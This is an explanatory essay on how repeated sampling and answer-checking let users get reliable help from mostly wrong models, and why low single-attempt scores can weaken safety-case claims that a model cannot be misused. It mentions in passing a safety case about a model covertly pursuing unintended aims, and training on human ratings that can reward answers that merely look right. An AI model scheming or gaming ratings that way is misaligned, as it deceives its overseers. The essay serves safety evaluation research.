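# How Skilled Users Get Reliable Help from Unreliable AI Models, and What This Means for Claims That a Model Is Too Weak to Be Misused

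## Background: arguing that a model is too weak to be misused

AI developers sometimes defend releasing a model by arguing that it is too weak to cause or enable serious harm, whoever uses it and even without safeguards. This is called an inability argument. The evidence usually comes from tests in which the model fails most of the questions or tasks. An inability argument is normally part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given setting.

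A test score of this kind measures how often the model is right. But a user can ask the same question many times, throw away the bad answers and keep a good one, so a low score may not show that the model is too weak to be misused.

### Safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to the accidents of the 1960s to 1980s in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. Those industries had relied on fixed design rules for safety, and critics objected that following the rules did not lead developers to examine the safety of their systems comprehensively. The aerospace, nuclear power and car industries have all used safety cases, and according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026), they now appear in the safety policies of leading AI developers.

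Buhl and colleagues describe four components of a safety case. The objectives define "safe enough", in one of their examples as a yearly probability below one in ten million of an event that kills at least a thousand people. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, for instance that the public can reach the model only through the developer's servers, or that the case expires once users have found better ways of prompting the model.

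A safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise. A test result that is just as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one therefore doesn't support the case, and the developer has to find better evidence. Critics say that safety cases create false assurance because a sound one is so hard to write and to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, although most practitioners think they are effective.

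### The steps of an inability argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gave the inability argument its standard form. It compares an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. One can argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is in jail, because the robber is honest, or because a trusted security firm vouches for the diamond's safety. The inability argument is that the robber is an infant. This argument doesn't rely on safeguards or trust, so it has to hold even if somebody removes every restriction on the model.

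Reduced to its main line, the argument runs like this:

1. A red team (a group that plays the part of the attacker) lists threat scenarios, meaning ways in which users or the model itself could bring about an unacceptable outcome.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks. A proxy task is a test task whose result stands in for a dangerous capability that nobody can test directly. The design should ensure that a model which fails the proxy task could not carry out the scenario either.
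3. The developer sets a score threshold on the proxy tasks.
4. The model scores below the threshold, even after fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of the task to bring out any ability that ordinary prompting misses.
5. The developer concludes that the model adds no unacceptable risk.

Clymer and colleagues' example of a proxy task for the threat of biological weapons is scoring above 50% on a set of questions about the subject. Proxy tasks are unavoidable here because nobody can responsibly test whether a model helps a person build a weapon by letting the person try.

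The argument also depends heavily on two more premises. The first is that the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even if people modify it or add software around it (scaffolding) that makes it more effective. The second is that the red team is about as good at finding harmful uses as the real users will be. Clymer and colleagues admit that the second premise could be difficult to justify, because no red team will think of everything. They propose that the developer add a margin of safety by also testing easier versions of the dangerous task and showing that the model fails even at tasks much easier than the real one.

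Buhl and colleagues sketch an argument of the same type, in which the developer names several capability limits and gives evidence that the model crosses none of them. They expect early safety cases for AI to rest on inability, because methods for testing capabilities already exist. Later ones would need another basis, in their view, because sufficiently advanced models will cross the limits. Clymer and colleagues similarly rate capability tests as practical and potentially strong evidence, but think they scale poorly, since a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

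Google DeepMind used this kind of argument in a published inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case addresses the danger that the model itself might covertly pursue aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers examined it over three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise its clear structure but report that it leaves "severe harm" undefined and that some premises connecting the tested abilities to actual harm have thin support. One such premise is that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. As a counterexample, the reviewers cite the faulty CrowdStrike software update that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024. DeepMind's case concerns a model acting on its own, so an argument about misuse needs a further premise about what a person can do with the model's answers.

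### Uplift

The quantity that matters for misuse is uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with only search engines, books and ordinary software. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) insist on this baseline in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* because a model that repeats what a web search would find adds little.

Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio, performance with the model divided by performance without it. If programmers finish two of ten assignments in an afternoon alone and six with a model, the ratio is three. When a person could do nothing unaided, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny. However, a ratio can look dramatic when both numbers are tiny. Going from one success in a thousand attempts to five gives a ratio of five, while going from succeeding in half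 of attempts to all of them gives only two, so the absolute change should be reported alongside the ratio.

Vaccaro and colleagues ask that tests of uplift include at least three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people working with the model. Most capability scores come from testing the model alone.

### One piece of code, ten attempts

A harmless example introduces the remaining terms. A programmer wants a short function that reads dates in a dozen formats and converts them to one. She gives a model the same request ten times and gets ten different functions. Nine fail on at least one format, and one handles them all.

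Per-attempt accuracy is the probability that a single output is correct. Here it is about 10%, a rough estimate from ten attempts. Coverage is the probability that at least one of a given number of outputs is correct. If attempts succeed or fail independently, a per-attempt accuracy of 10% gives a coverage of about 65% at ten attempts.

Researchers write the two quantities as pass@1 and pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. The usual estimate of pass@k comes from Chen and colleagues' paper on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Researchers draw more than k outputs, count the correct ones, and calculate the probability that a random batch of k from those outputs contains at least one correct output. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the outputs must be independent draws from the model for the same prompt.

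A model's coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in a given number of attempts, can be much higher than its accuracy. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves problems from a standard mathematics test 27% of the time on average, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) puts its coverage at ten attempts at 61%. Coverage would have been 96% if every problem were equally hard, but the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, so extra attempts on those add little.

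Coverage alone doesn't help the programmer, because she needs to know which of the ten functions works. To find out, she needs a verifier, which is anything that accepts, rejects or ranks outputs, whether a person, a program, a physical test or another model. Her verifier might be a list of fifty dates with known conversions, which she runs through each function.

A verifier can fail in two ways. A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, such as a function that handles all fifty test dates but fails on the 29th of February. A false negative is a correct output that the verifier rejects, which happens if the programmer mistyped one of the fifty expected answers.

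Both problems are common in serious testing. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a test of open mathematical problems that accepts a proposed formula when it matches a known number to many decimal places, which is good evidence but not proof. It also mentions another collection that dropped two problems in July 2026 because its checking programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. The paper's own test uses Lean, a computer language in which a program checks every step of a proof. This almost eliminates false positives, but a model that finds a correct argument and fails to write it out in Lean gets no credit.

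How often the programmer gets working code therefore depends on both the model and her list of dates. Her success rate cannot exceed coverage. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) points out that this rate reaches coverage only when the verifier always picks a correct output if one exists.

### The user whom the argument takes for granted

Suppose a developer tests the same model on date functions, allowing one attempt at each, and reports a score of 10%, well below a pass threshold of 50%. Does that score show that the model gives a programmer no real help?

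A model that succeeds one time in ten is little help if the programmer acts on its first answer. Nine times in ten the code is broken, and she finds out when the dates come out wrong. If she instead asks the same model ten times and runs each answer on her fifty test dates, she has about a 65% chance of getting a working function for a few minutes' effort, even though the model's score hasn't changed.

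An inability argument that rests on a low per-attempt score assumes a user who depends on the model for everything and cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Neither Clymer and colleagues nor Buhl and colleagues state this assumption. It enters when a developer scores each answer as right or wrong and treats the average as a measure of usefulness. Clymer and colleagues illustrate their 50% threshold with a terrorist who asks a chatbot for complete instructions. Accuracy on questions is a sensible measure of how much a model helps someone that dependent on it, but it is a much poorer guide to what a trained person could do by asking repeatedly and discarding whatever looks wrong.

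In Vaccaro and colleagues' terms, the argument uses a score for the model alone to draw a conclusion about a person working with the model. That step needs a premise that the score doesn't supply. The general form of the argument leaves room for this premise, because it requires that failure on the proxy task rule out the threat scenario and that the red team match real users. A developer could try to meet those requirements by reporting coverage as well as accuracy, or by having specialists work with the model and measuring what they achieve. The objection is to treating a low score on single attempts as enough to meet them.

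High coverage does not prove uplift either. A person who cannot check ten answers has no way to choose among them, and may be worse off than before if nine are wrong and persuasive. An expert who could have written a function in twenty minutes gains little from reading ten drafts of it. How much a mostly wrong model helps depends on how easily the user can check its answers and what they could have done without it.

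### Which models and tasks this now concerns

In late 2026, the leading models are no longer usually wrong on many kinds of task. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best single-run result on the main set, at 29%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once over 32 runs. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest tier, where an earlier Anthropic model had scored below 10% at the start of the year.

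Models are still inconsistent on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on elementary problems that most people can solve. The five best were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their average fell to about 86% when they had to succeed every time across closely related versions of a problem. That shortfall matters a great deal to a company that wants to automate a process, but much less to a person who needs one good answer and can recognise it.

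Scores remain low on the hardest work, and among smaller and older models. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tests models on demanding professional tasks from fields such as chip design, law, biology and cybersecurity, and the best model scores 12%. Adamczewski and Bloom's Lean test consists of 68 open conjectures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on it and the four other models scored zero, with one attempt per problem, a $300 budget and a 72-hour limit.

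That 3% score was accurate for the tested models and their budget, but it was a poor guide to how long the problems would stay open. All of them were unsolved in August 2026, and by 29 October people and AI systems had settled 17 between them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single large release of proofs by OpenAI, and the count includes work done with other systems and bigger budgets, so it cannot be attributed to repeated sampling from the tested models.

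## When recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one

The programmer with fifty test dates can use a model that is wrong nine times in ten, because testing a function on those dates takes her far less work than writing one. The difference in difficulty between producing a correct answer and recognising one is called the generator–verifier gap.

For a given task, person and set of tools, let G be the effort the person needs to produce a correct answer without the model. Let V be the effort they need to decide whether a given answer is correct, with few enough mistakes for the purpose. The gap between them is wide when V is much smaller than G, closes when the two are equal, and reverses when V is larger.

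The less accurate the model is, the faster checking must be compared with writing for filtering to save time. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of being correct, the programmer checks ten functions on average to find one that works. Suppose she could write the function herself in twenty minutes. If a check takes ten seconds, ten checks take less than two minutes and the model saves her time. If she has to read each function for five minutes, ten checks take fifty minutes and she would do better to write it herself.

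Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives an extreme case. Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second, because it only requires multiplying them. Cook considers an unreliable AI model acceptable where checking an answer is this much easier than finding one.

### Another measure with the same name

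Engineers also use the term "generation-verification gap" for a measure of how well a verifier performs. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* defines it as coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among those sampled, minus the verifier's success rate in picking a correct answer. The paper's main test drew 100 answers per question from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on four sets of mathematics, science and general questions. Coverage averaged 91.9%. Picking the most common answer succeeded 72.2% of the time, leaving a gap of 19.7 points. The paper's method, a weighted combination of imperfect AI judges, reached 87.7% and cut the gap to 4.2 points.

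Filtering answers is easier when recognising a correct answer is much easier than producing one, but a verifier can still miss correct answers that the model produced. The engineering gap is the difference between how often a set of attempts includes a correct answer and how often the verifier selects one. More attempts can widen this gap. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), sixteen attempts included a correct answer for 68.93% of a hard set of problems, but the selection method got only 37.99% right. That gap of 30.94 percentage points was up from 22.45 at eight attempts.

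Other researchers use the term for the gain from filtering. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, subtract a model's ordinary accuracy from its accuracy after a verifier has filtered its outputs. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) similarly counts the gap as positive when choosing among several answers beats giving a single one. A larger gap is better on this measure, so readers have to check a paper's formula before interpreting the gap it reports.

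### Finding a route and checking one

The standard example from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, is the Hamiltonian cycle. On a map of towns and roads, this is a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

Checking a proposed round trip through twenty towns is much easier than finding one. To check it, one confirms that every town appears once and that a road joins each town to the next, which means looking up twenty roads. Finding a trip is harder because there are about 60 million billion possible orders. Clever methods skip most of them, but the worst-case running time of every known method still grows extremely fast as the number of towns increases. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists. This would follow from the unproven conjecture that P ≠ NP, which holds that some problems with quickly checkable solutions cannot be solved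 quickly.

The easy check works only for a proposed trip. Nobody knows a comparably quick way to confirm, in general, that a map has no such trip.

Does a language model that recognises correct trips also have to be able to produce them? Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that it does not. They studied a way of turning a language model into a verifier by scoring each answer according to how much training has changed its probability:

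score = β × ln(probability after training ÷ probability before training)

Here β is a positive constant. The model counts as a verifier if every correct answer scores at least δ higher than every wrong one. The theorem is that a model can meet this condition even if training multiplies its total probability of a correct answer by at most e^(δ/β). When δ is three times β, that factor is about 20. A model that began with a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a correct trip could therefore end with a chance of at most about twenty in a billion and still rank every correct trip above every wrong one.

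Razin and colleagues call a model an efficient generator if its chance of answering correctly shrinks no faster than polynomially as questions get longer, so the number of attempts needed stays manageable. The theorem implies that if the original model is not an efficient generator, the verifier made from it need not be an efficient generator either.

In one experiment, Pythia-1B, a small language model, was trained on maps, each paired with one correct and one incorrect trip. On new maps, it ranked the correct trip higher in 99.3% of pairs. When asked to produce trips itself, it never produced a correct one, even for the maps it had trained on.

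The theorem shows what is possible rather than what is typical, and choosing between two trips is a limited form of checking. Filtering this model's own outputs would be useless, because none of them would be correct. But a developer who tested only what the model produces would score it zero and learn nothing about its ability to check trips from another source.

### Ways of checking an answer

According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a good verifier accepts only what is true, takes far less work than producing an answer, and cannot be fooled even by a model trained to fool it. The paper finds such verifiers only for formal proofs, running programs and the rules of games. The third condition matters less for someone who filters the outputs of a model that nobody trained against their check. It still matters, though, because developers train many models on human ratings, which can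 reward answers that merely look right.

The usual way to check code is to run it. Once tests exist, a computer can often apply them to hundreds of programs in seconds or minutes, so most of the work is in writing the tests. Tests miss any error they don't trigger. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) measured the resulting loss with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, using up to 500 programs per task and tests written by a model. Even the best possible use of the test results left accuracy 5.4 to 18.6 percentage points below coverage (the share of tasks with at least one correct program) across four benchmarks. On the worst benchmark, correct and incorrect programs often behaved identically on the tests.

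Formal proof checking with a program such as Lean is stricter, and it usually takes only seconds or minutes once the proof is finished. Most of the effort goes into writing the statement and the proof in a formal language, and *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* notes that Lean cannot process every mathematical proof. The checker also cannot detect a bad translation, so it will accept a valid proof of a formal statement that differs from what the user meant.

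Physical testing checks things that have to work in the physical world, such as a battery or a bridge joint. It takes materials, equipment and skilled labour, and results can take anywhere from an hour to several years. Each candidate design may need its own experiment. A test can miss failures that occur only under untested conditions, and it can reject a good design because the prototype was badly built. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* attributes faster progress in the digital world to how quickly people can repeat trials there.

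A user who has a trusted source can check an answer against it in seconds or minutes. Wei gives the example of a competition maths problem, which is trivial to mark with the answer key. Another is BrowseComp, a set of questions that may require searching hundreds of websites to answer, although a direct search can often confirm a proposed answer much faster. This check misses errors in the source itself, and it doesn't work for answers too new to appear in any source.

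An expert can check almost any answer by reading it, with no preparation, but each answer takes minutes, hours or days of a scarce person's time. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* describes human judging as expensive, noisy and difficult to scale. Readers also miss subtle flaws in long work. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gives the example of large bodies of code, where people overlook many bugs but can judge much more easily whether a bug is real once somebody has pointed it out. An expert may therefore verify answers better with the help of a second model that lists suspected errors. People without training in the subject are much worse at checking answers by reading them.

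Users can combine these checks. An engineer might read ten designs, discard seven that are obviously unsound, look up the material limits for the other three and build only one. Doing the easiest checks first means that few designs need the most expensive one. Wrong answers can still pass every check, and Iyengar shows that these false positives limit how much more attempts can help.

### Where the gap narrows or reverses

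For some tasks, checking an answer is no easier than producing one. Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

A long plan with one hidden flaw is harder to check. Finding the flaw is enough to reject the plan, but before accepting it a reader has to examine every step and how the steps affect one another. In an extreme version of this problem from computer science, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide for every program whether it will stop.

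Someone filtering answers doesn't have to judge every plan. They can discard any that are too tangled to follow and ask for another in smaller steps. This wastes some correct plans, which is tolerable if new ones are easy to get. It doesn't help when a plan is flawed because of something it never mentions, such as a local condition the reader doesn't know about.

An answer can be harder to check than to produce when testing it takes a long time. Wei's example is a new diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test on a general population. If a model proposed ten diets and one of them worked, the user would need ten long trials to find it. An organisation with enough money could run the trials at the same time, but anybody else would have to rely on an early sign, such as weight after a month. That would be quicker, but the user could end up choosing a diet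 that does harm later.

Judging which idea is worth trying is a different problem, because an idea can be correct and still worthless. *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a short script that produced a true equation involving π, the golden ratio and the zeta function. A computer verified the equation instantly, but its mathematical content is just 1 + 1 = 2.

Li and colleagues then prove a more general result. In their model, a generator has a perfect proof checker and access to the existing literature, which contains a fraction α of all valuable statements, and it has to find the rest. In the family of cases they analyse most closely, a generator that is allowed only finitely many worthless statements can cover at most α/2 of the valuable ones. If it is allowed infinitely many, the limit rises to 1 − α/2, even if the worthless statements' share of its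 output shrinks towards zero. If the literature contains 40% of all valuable statements, the limits are 20% and 80%.

The proof checker cannot identify which true statements are valuable, so the generator has to learn this from examples. This is a theorem about endless streams of statements, and it gives no success rate for a scientist choosing among ten research ideas. An experienced scientist may choose well, but their judgement is then a second verifier with its own error rate, which a perfect test of correctness does not measure.

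### Facts that a model recognises but cannot recall

Recognising a correct answer also seems no easier than producing one when the question is about an isolated fact. A person who doesn't know the capital of a country can't tell whether a proposed capital is right, and with an atlas, finding it is as easy as checking it. Song and colleagues found the same pattern when models filtered their own answers to 3,610 trivia questions. The largest model they report on, Qwen-2 72B, answered 41% correctly, but filtering changed accuracy by less than one percentage point at every model size.

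Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, reached a different result by controlling what the models had learned. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and wrote ten training sentences for each. They trained models of two sizes from each of four open families, and tested them throughout training with questions to answer and statements to judge.

The models learned to judge the statements before they could answer the questions. The gap usually closed with more training, although in one small model it lasted until the end. When the researchers then trained the models on about a thousand unrelated sentences, the ability to answer collapsed, while the ability to judge declined more slowly and levelled off higher. When the researchers replaced the original facts with new ones, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the new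 and the old answer as true.

To see whether the pattern holds in commercial models, Davidson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families on real facts from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores, and winning lottery numbers. They made the false statements by altering the true figures slightly, for example by moving an index value by up to 2%. The averages over the three kinds of fact were as follows.

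| Model | Answers correctly | Accepts a true statement | Rejects a false statement | Average of the two checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% |

The smaller GPT-5.4 models are less useful as verifiers. When checking true-or-false statements, where guessing scores 50%, the largest model scores 23 points above chance, the medium one 13 points above, and GPT-5.4 nano below chance. The raw gap between checking and answering nevertheless grows as the models get smaller, from 28 points to 39 for nano, the widest in the table. This gap is misleading because guessing scores almost nothing when the answer is an exact share index value. More reasoning effort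 barely changed the share of correct answers, but it made the GPT-5.4 models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

A model that often fails to produce the right answer can still help a user choose between two candidate answers. On NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Davidson and colleagues imagine two people who disagree about a score, one of whom is right, and who ask the model about each claim separately. If the model's two judgements are independent, it accepts only the true score 70% of the time (80% × 88%) and only the false score 2.4% of the time (20% × 12%). In the remaining cases it accepts both claims or neither.

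Davidson and colleagues suggest that the trivia study found no gap because its models had already seen the facts often enough for the gap to close. That is possible, but the difference between the two studies' tasks may also matter. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers, and a model is likely to find its own mistakes plausible. The newer study mostly used false statements that the model had not written.

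The newer study also cites work in which models are better at producing answers than at judging them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. On 10 of them, at least one of the models was better than people at writing a response but worse at picking the right response from a list. GPT-4 chose the correct summary of a news article every time when the wrong options were obviously off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

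Those models are old. The comparison is also with people, so it doesn't show that judging was harder than writing for the model. But the drop from 100% to 19% shows how much a verifier's score depends on the wrong answers it has to reject. Davidson and colleagues think the paradox concerns a different class of task from factual recall, and leave open why the gap between judging and producing answers runs in opposite directions for the two.

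### Who is checking, and with what

Song and colleagues also had one model filter another's answers to mathematics problems, varying the generator and the verifier separately. Filtering improved the answers more when the verifier was more capable, and less when the generator was, because a more capable generator's mistakes were harder to spot.

The result was similar for 288 small Sudoku puzzles, where the rules make answers simple to check in principle. Filtering its own answers raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from about 9% to 26%, but the three smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing. Only the largest model could take advantage of the puzzles being easy to check. These experiments used models as verifiers, but people also differ in what they can check. A fluent reader of Finnish can quickly reject a bad Finnish translation, while someone who doesn't know the language needs a dictionary,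 a friend or another model.

The size of the gap therefore depends on the task, the user and the available tests, so it cannot be established by measuring the model alone. It can also change after the measurement. Wei observes that people can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a good set of test cases in advance. If somebody publishes such a set after a model's release, anyone who downloads the set can filter the model's answers with less effort, even though the model and its score have not changed.

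## The argument from filtering, premise by premise

Easy checking is not enough to make a mostly wrong model useful. The programmer with fifty test dates also needs a working function to turn up before she loses patience, and she needs the broken ones to do no damage along the way. Written out in full, the argument that a person can get reliable help by filtering unreliable answers has four premises:

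1. A correct answer appears within a number of attempts that the user can afford.
2. The user can tell the correct answer from the wrong ones.
3. Sampling and checking together cost less than getting the answer another way.
4. The user can survive the failed attempts, and any errors that slip past the check.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The weak conclusion is that a low score does not by itself show that a model gives no uplift. The strong conclusion is that the model gives substantial uplift.

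The weak conclusion requires only that all four premises could hold for a model with that score. If they could, the score is compatible with uplift, and the developer needs other evidence to rule uplift out. All four premises do hold for the date functions, with a per-attempt accuracy of about 10%. A developer can still defend a model by showing that a premise fails in the threat scenario, for instance because nobody likely to attempt it could recognise a correct answer. This requires evidence about the users and the task, which the developer has to collect separately.

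The strong conclusion holds only if all four premises are true of a particular task and of the people who would attempt it. The saving must also be large, since a programmer who saves thirty seconds satisfies every premise but gains almost nothing. If any premise is false, the argument fails, although the model might still help in another way, such as by giving a wrong answer that the user knows how to correct.

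### How soon a correct answer turns up

Let p be the model's per-attempt accuracy on one task. Suppose the attempts are independent, so that each is a fresh draw with the same p whatever happened before. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Coverage is what remains:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.05, a single attempt fails 95% of the time. The probability that 14 attempts all fail is 0.95^14, or about 0.49, so coverage is about 51%. With 59 attempts, coverage is about 95%. The first correct answer takes 20 attempts on average (1/p).

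When the chance p of a correct answer on each attempt is small, a user needs roughly 0.7/p attempts for an even chance of getting at least one correct answer, and roughly 3/p for a 95% chance. If a model is right once in a thousand attempts, a 95% chance therefore takes about 3,000 attempts. That may be practical for someone with an automatic test, but a person who spends five minutes reading each answer would need 250 hours.

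Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive the same formula and compare it with results from the Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that the independence assumption excludes any method in which later attempts depend on earlier ones, such as the common practice of having a model repair its code after seeing an error message. Such methods may do better than the formula predicts, while attempts that all share one misunderstanding do worse.

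### Why an average score is ambiguous

The formula describes one task with one value of p. A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, and very different models can have the same average. The table compares four imaginary models that all score 5% and shows the share of tasks each one solves at least once.

| How the 5% average arises | 1 attempt | 14 attempts | 59 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
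| A 5% chance on every task | 5% | 51% | 95% |
| Chances spread evenly between 0 and 10% | 5% | 47% | 83% |
| A 10% chance on half the tasks, none on the rest | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| Certain success on one task in twenty, none elsewhere | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Filtering greatly helps a user with a particular task if the model has a one-in-twenty chance of solving each task, but it doesn't help if the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others. For a given average score, coverage is highest when the model has an equal chance on every task, so putting the average into the formula gives an upper limit on coverage.

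Real models fall between these extremes. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave models 32 independent attempts at each of 89 tasks done by typing commands into a computer. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, succeeded in 21.6% of attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved more than 99.9% of them at least once in 32 attempts, but it solved 56.2%. On an easier set of 100 tasks, it succeeded in 42% of attempts and solved 85% of the tasks at least once.

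Users can't rely on the model's own estimates to decide which tasks are worth more attempts. Before attempting one task in the harder set, Qwen3.5-9B estimated its chance of success at 88%, then failed all 32 attempts.

The model with the lower average success rate can even be the better one for a user who filters. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) tested four leading models on simulated banking work, with eight attempts at each task. On 25 tasks involving a conversation with a bank employee, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 42.5% of attempts and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 36.5%, a difference too small to be conclusive with so few tasks. But Grok solved 22 of the tasks at least once, while Sol solved only 14 at least once. Sol completed five tasks on all eight attempts, and Grok completed none on all eight.

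A run of failures is ambiguous too, since it can reflect bad luck or inability. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 263 tasks between 6 and 31 times each and never solved 59% of them. The paper warns that a task the agent has a 10% chance of solving per run will stay unsolved in eight runs 43% of the time. Even with a 30% chance per run, a task would stay unsolved about 6% of the time. The basic agent failed 83 tasks in all eight of its runs, and modified versions solved seven of those tasks in eight further runs. The paper attributes this to chance rather than to the modifications. The other 76 stayed unsolved, so bad luck over a few runs does not explain most of the failures.

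One attempt per task is not enough to distinguish these possibilities, and public data on newer models often include only one. In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected results from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Almost all models released before September 2024 had ten attempts at each problem, but most later models had only one, because the people submitting results run reasoning models once per problem.

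### From ten attempts to ten thousand

In the best-known experiments on repeated sampling, published in *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at problems in mathematics and programming. They also ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a Chinese open model, up to 250 times on each of 300 real software bugs and feature requests from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. The model solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% within 250 attempts. The best system of the time solved 43% with one attempt.

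Some of the smallest models improved most. With 10,000 attempts per problem instead of one, the share of competitive programming problems that Google's Gemma-2B solved rose from 0.02% to 7.1%, and the share of mathematics problems that Pythia-160M solved rose from 0.27% to 57%. Lucky guesses may account for part of the mathematics result, because the marking considered only the final answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct answers and found valid reasoning in over 90%, but those solutions came from a much stronger model working on easier problems.

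More attempts did not always help. All eight Pythia models scored zero on the programming problems, even after 10,000 attempts at each. More attempts also helped little when there was no reliable way to check the answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of mathematics problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the share for which the best automatic selection method chose a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.41%.

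Coverage across a whole benchmark also grew much more slowly than the formula predicts for a single task. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to a minority of tasks on which the chance of success is tiny. Each task's failure rate falls exponentially with more attempts, but the hardest tasks remain unsolved long after the others, so the average failure rate falls more slowly. In the table's second row, where the chances of success range from 0 to 10%, doubling the attempts from 59 to 118 only halves the share of unsolved tasks, from 17% to 8%. On a single task with a 5% chance of success, the same doubling cuts the probability of failure from 5% to 0.2%.

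Tasks with tiny chances of success also make coverage hard to forecast. This matters to a developer who can run only ten attempts per task but whose users will together make thousands. According to Kazdan and colleagues, the usual method fits a straight line to the early results on a logarithmic scale, and it often predicts that the model will solve more than 100% of the problems. They instead estimate how the chance of success varies from problem to problem, and use most of their attempts on the hardest ones. This was more accurate on mathematics and programming problems for which they had 10,000 attempts each, but they could not detect chances much below one in 10,000 with that many attempts.

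Later work has moved from separate attempts to long runs in which a model can submit repeatedly. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 leading models on software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. Models could use ten to a thousand times as much text per run as published tests usually allow, and could submit up to 999 times on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Repeated submission improved results on all five. Newer models usually scored higher with the large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, so a test with a small fixed budget may understate newer models' abilities more than older models'.

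The formula for independent attempts doesn't apply to these runs, because each submission could build on the one before. In half of the main experiment, the model also received feedback on whether each submission was correct. This feedback amounts to a perfect verifier, which many users don't have.

### What the attempts cost

Each attempt takes the user some effort s to get the sample and V to check it. A correct answer therefore takes (s + V)/p on average, and filtering saves effort if this is less than G, the effort of producing a correct answer without the model.

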